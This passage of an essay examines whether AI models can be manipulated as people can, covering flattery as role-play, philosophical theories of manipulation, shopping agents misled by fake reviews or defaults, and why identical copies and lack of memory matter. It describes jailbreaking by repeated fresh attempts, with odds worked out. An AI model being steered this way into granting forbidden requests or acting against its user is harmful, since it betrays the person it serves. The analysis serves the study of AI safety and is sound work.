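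On this account, flattery makes the conversation look more like one in which the flattered person gives way, so the model is more likely to answer as a character who gives way. The flattery doesn't win over the model itself. A novelist can likewise write a convincing scene about a vain man who falls for a compliment without falling for it herself.

One possible reply is that people may also form their opinions on the spot, as Bem's self-perception theory implies, so a lack of settled opinions would not by itself distinguish models from people. Another is that Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before post-training. Current assistants have been trained extensively towards one character, and that training can give them biases of their own, as Llama 3.1 shows. A model that reasons before answering can also record its chosen object in a hidden monologue and keep to it, a possibility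 Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote.

They also concede that the difference between acting for oneself and role-playing it "starts to look a little moot" once the role-play affects the world. A shopping agent that is only playing a gullible customer still orders the wrong pasta. The role-play account is therefore most useful as a warning about words such as "believed" and "felt obliged". It doesn't establish that the process differs from the human one, because a network might portray a flattered person through a process very like being flattered, or through one more like a novelist's knowledge of vanity. We are unlikely to be able to tell which from its answers alone.

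### Manipulating a model or making it err

Many people already speak of manipulating models. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes manipulation as covertly subverting a person's decision-making, but also lists "manipulating AI agents" among the risks from outsiders. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines persuasion and manipulation as shifts in "human or model opinions", often against the target's best interests, which assumes that a model has interests. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation only for human targets, as using information technology to covertly influence "another person's decision-making" by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

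The word "manipulate" also has a neutral sense, as when a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane. Someone who holds a lit match under a thermostat manipulates it in this sense and makes it wrongly turn off the heating in a cold room. It would be odd to call this manipulation in the sense that applies to people, because the thermostat has no reasoning to interfere with. Whether a language model is more like the thermostat or the person depends on what manipulation does to people, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into three groups.

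Some theories hold that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason. This can apply to a model, even though arguments and flattery both reach it as text and pass through the same network. In the grocery shop, Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped favouring the preselected product when it reasoned at length, so without that reasoning the default had succeeded by avoiding a process that would have defeated it. Many of these theories also require the influence to stay hidden from the target. The reasoning models in the 2026 Wharton study sometimes remarked on a tactic and then resisted it, which is at least functionally similar to noticing it. Whether a model is ever conscious of anything is a separate question, so it remains open whether a theory that requires consciousness applies to models.

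Other theories treat manipulation as trickery, which gives the target a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind. A shopping agent that acts on a fake review has made the mistake that someone intended it to make. But if Shanahan and colleagues are right that chatbots have no literal beliefs, the agent made an error but could not have been tricked in the full sense.

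The remaining theories, which treat manipulation as pressure, fit models worst. Nagging and emotional blackmail work by giving refusal bad consequences, and a model faces none when it refuses. A prompt can describe one, such as a system that will soon restart, but the model only reads about it.

Two recent theories in the Encyclopedia's entry lead to opposite answers. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator turns the target's ability to act for reasons against the target. AI agents that compare products to meet a user's goal have at least a modest version of this ability, and a misleading page can exploit it. Shlomo Cohen argues that the idea of manipulation rests on the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. If a model is literally a mechanism, comparing it to one reveals nothing.

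One can also define manipulation by the influencer's aims. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses the best-known theory of this type, Robert Noggle's, which holds that an act is manipulative only if the influencer intends to influence someone's attitudes in a certain way. A fraudster might flatter a company's support agent without knowing whether it is a person or a model. The fraudster's intention is the same either way, so the attempt is the same sort of act, even if only a person has attitudes to corrupt.

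Manipulating a model may still be wrong for different reasons than manipulating a person. The Encyclopedia lists harm to the target, loss of autonomy and treating a person as a thing as common explanations of why manipulation is wrong. None of these clearly applies to a model, unless models have interests or autonomy that matter morally, but they can apply to the person the model works for. In an example by Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a hospital bed pretends to be suicidal and fools a police officer. The psychiatrist sees through him, but he still steers her into admitting him, because the hospital's rules oblige her to act on the officer's request. A shop that misleads a shopping agent similarly steers the agent's user, who never sees the page and ends up with a product they didn't want.

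The claim that influencing a model and influencing a person are the same sort of act holds only on some theories of manipulation. It is strongest if manipulation only requires steering a decision away from good reasons, and weakest if the target must feel pressure or a person must be wronged. Theorists are unlikely to settle this soon, because even for human targets, researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

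### Many copies and no memory

Whichever theory is right, models' situation differs from people's in at least two ways. First, a company can run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weaknesses. Suppose a trick has a 10% chance of working on any given person. Among 1,000 people who respond independently, it would work on about 100, and almost never on fewer than 70 or more than 130. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular model has the weakness, and that all its copies respond alike. The trick then works on all 1,000 copies or on none, so the average is still 100 but the worst case is 1,000.

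Real cases lie between these extremes. People share weaknesses too, which is why some techniques work on enough people to have names, and copies of a model vary with their instructions and with chance. Some models still come close to the all-or-nothing case, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the grocery shop's defaults. A shared weakness also has an advantage, because a developer who fixes the model fixes every copy, whereas people have to learn about a fraud more or less one by one.

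A model may also keep no memory of an attempt to mislead it. Shanahan and colleagues mention a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, which still names France as champion. A user can correct it, but the correction lasts only as long as the conversation. The model also loses anything it learned about a trick when the conversation ends, unless the product saves notes between conversations or the developer uses the record of the conversation in later training.

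This gives an attacker as many first attempts as they like. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that grants a forbidden request 2% of the time will grant it at least once in 50 fresh conversations with a probability of 64%. If persuasion multiplies the odds of each attempt by 1.9, as in the 2026 Wharton study, the probability rises to 85%. Persuasion helps, but most of the danger comes from being able to start again. Fifty requests to the same person would probably meet growing suspicion. (A provider that monitors its users can close an account after a few tries, which makes the attacker's position less comfortable than the formula implies.)

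Neither difference proves that influencing a model is a different kind of act. A person with severe amnesia who loses their savings to a fraudster has still been manipulated, even if they forget it by evening. But because they can't learn from the fraud, somebody else has to keep a record of it. For a model, that is its developer or the company that runs it.
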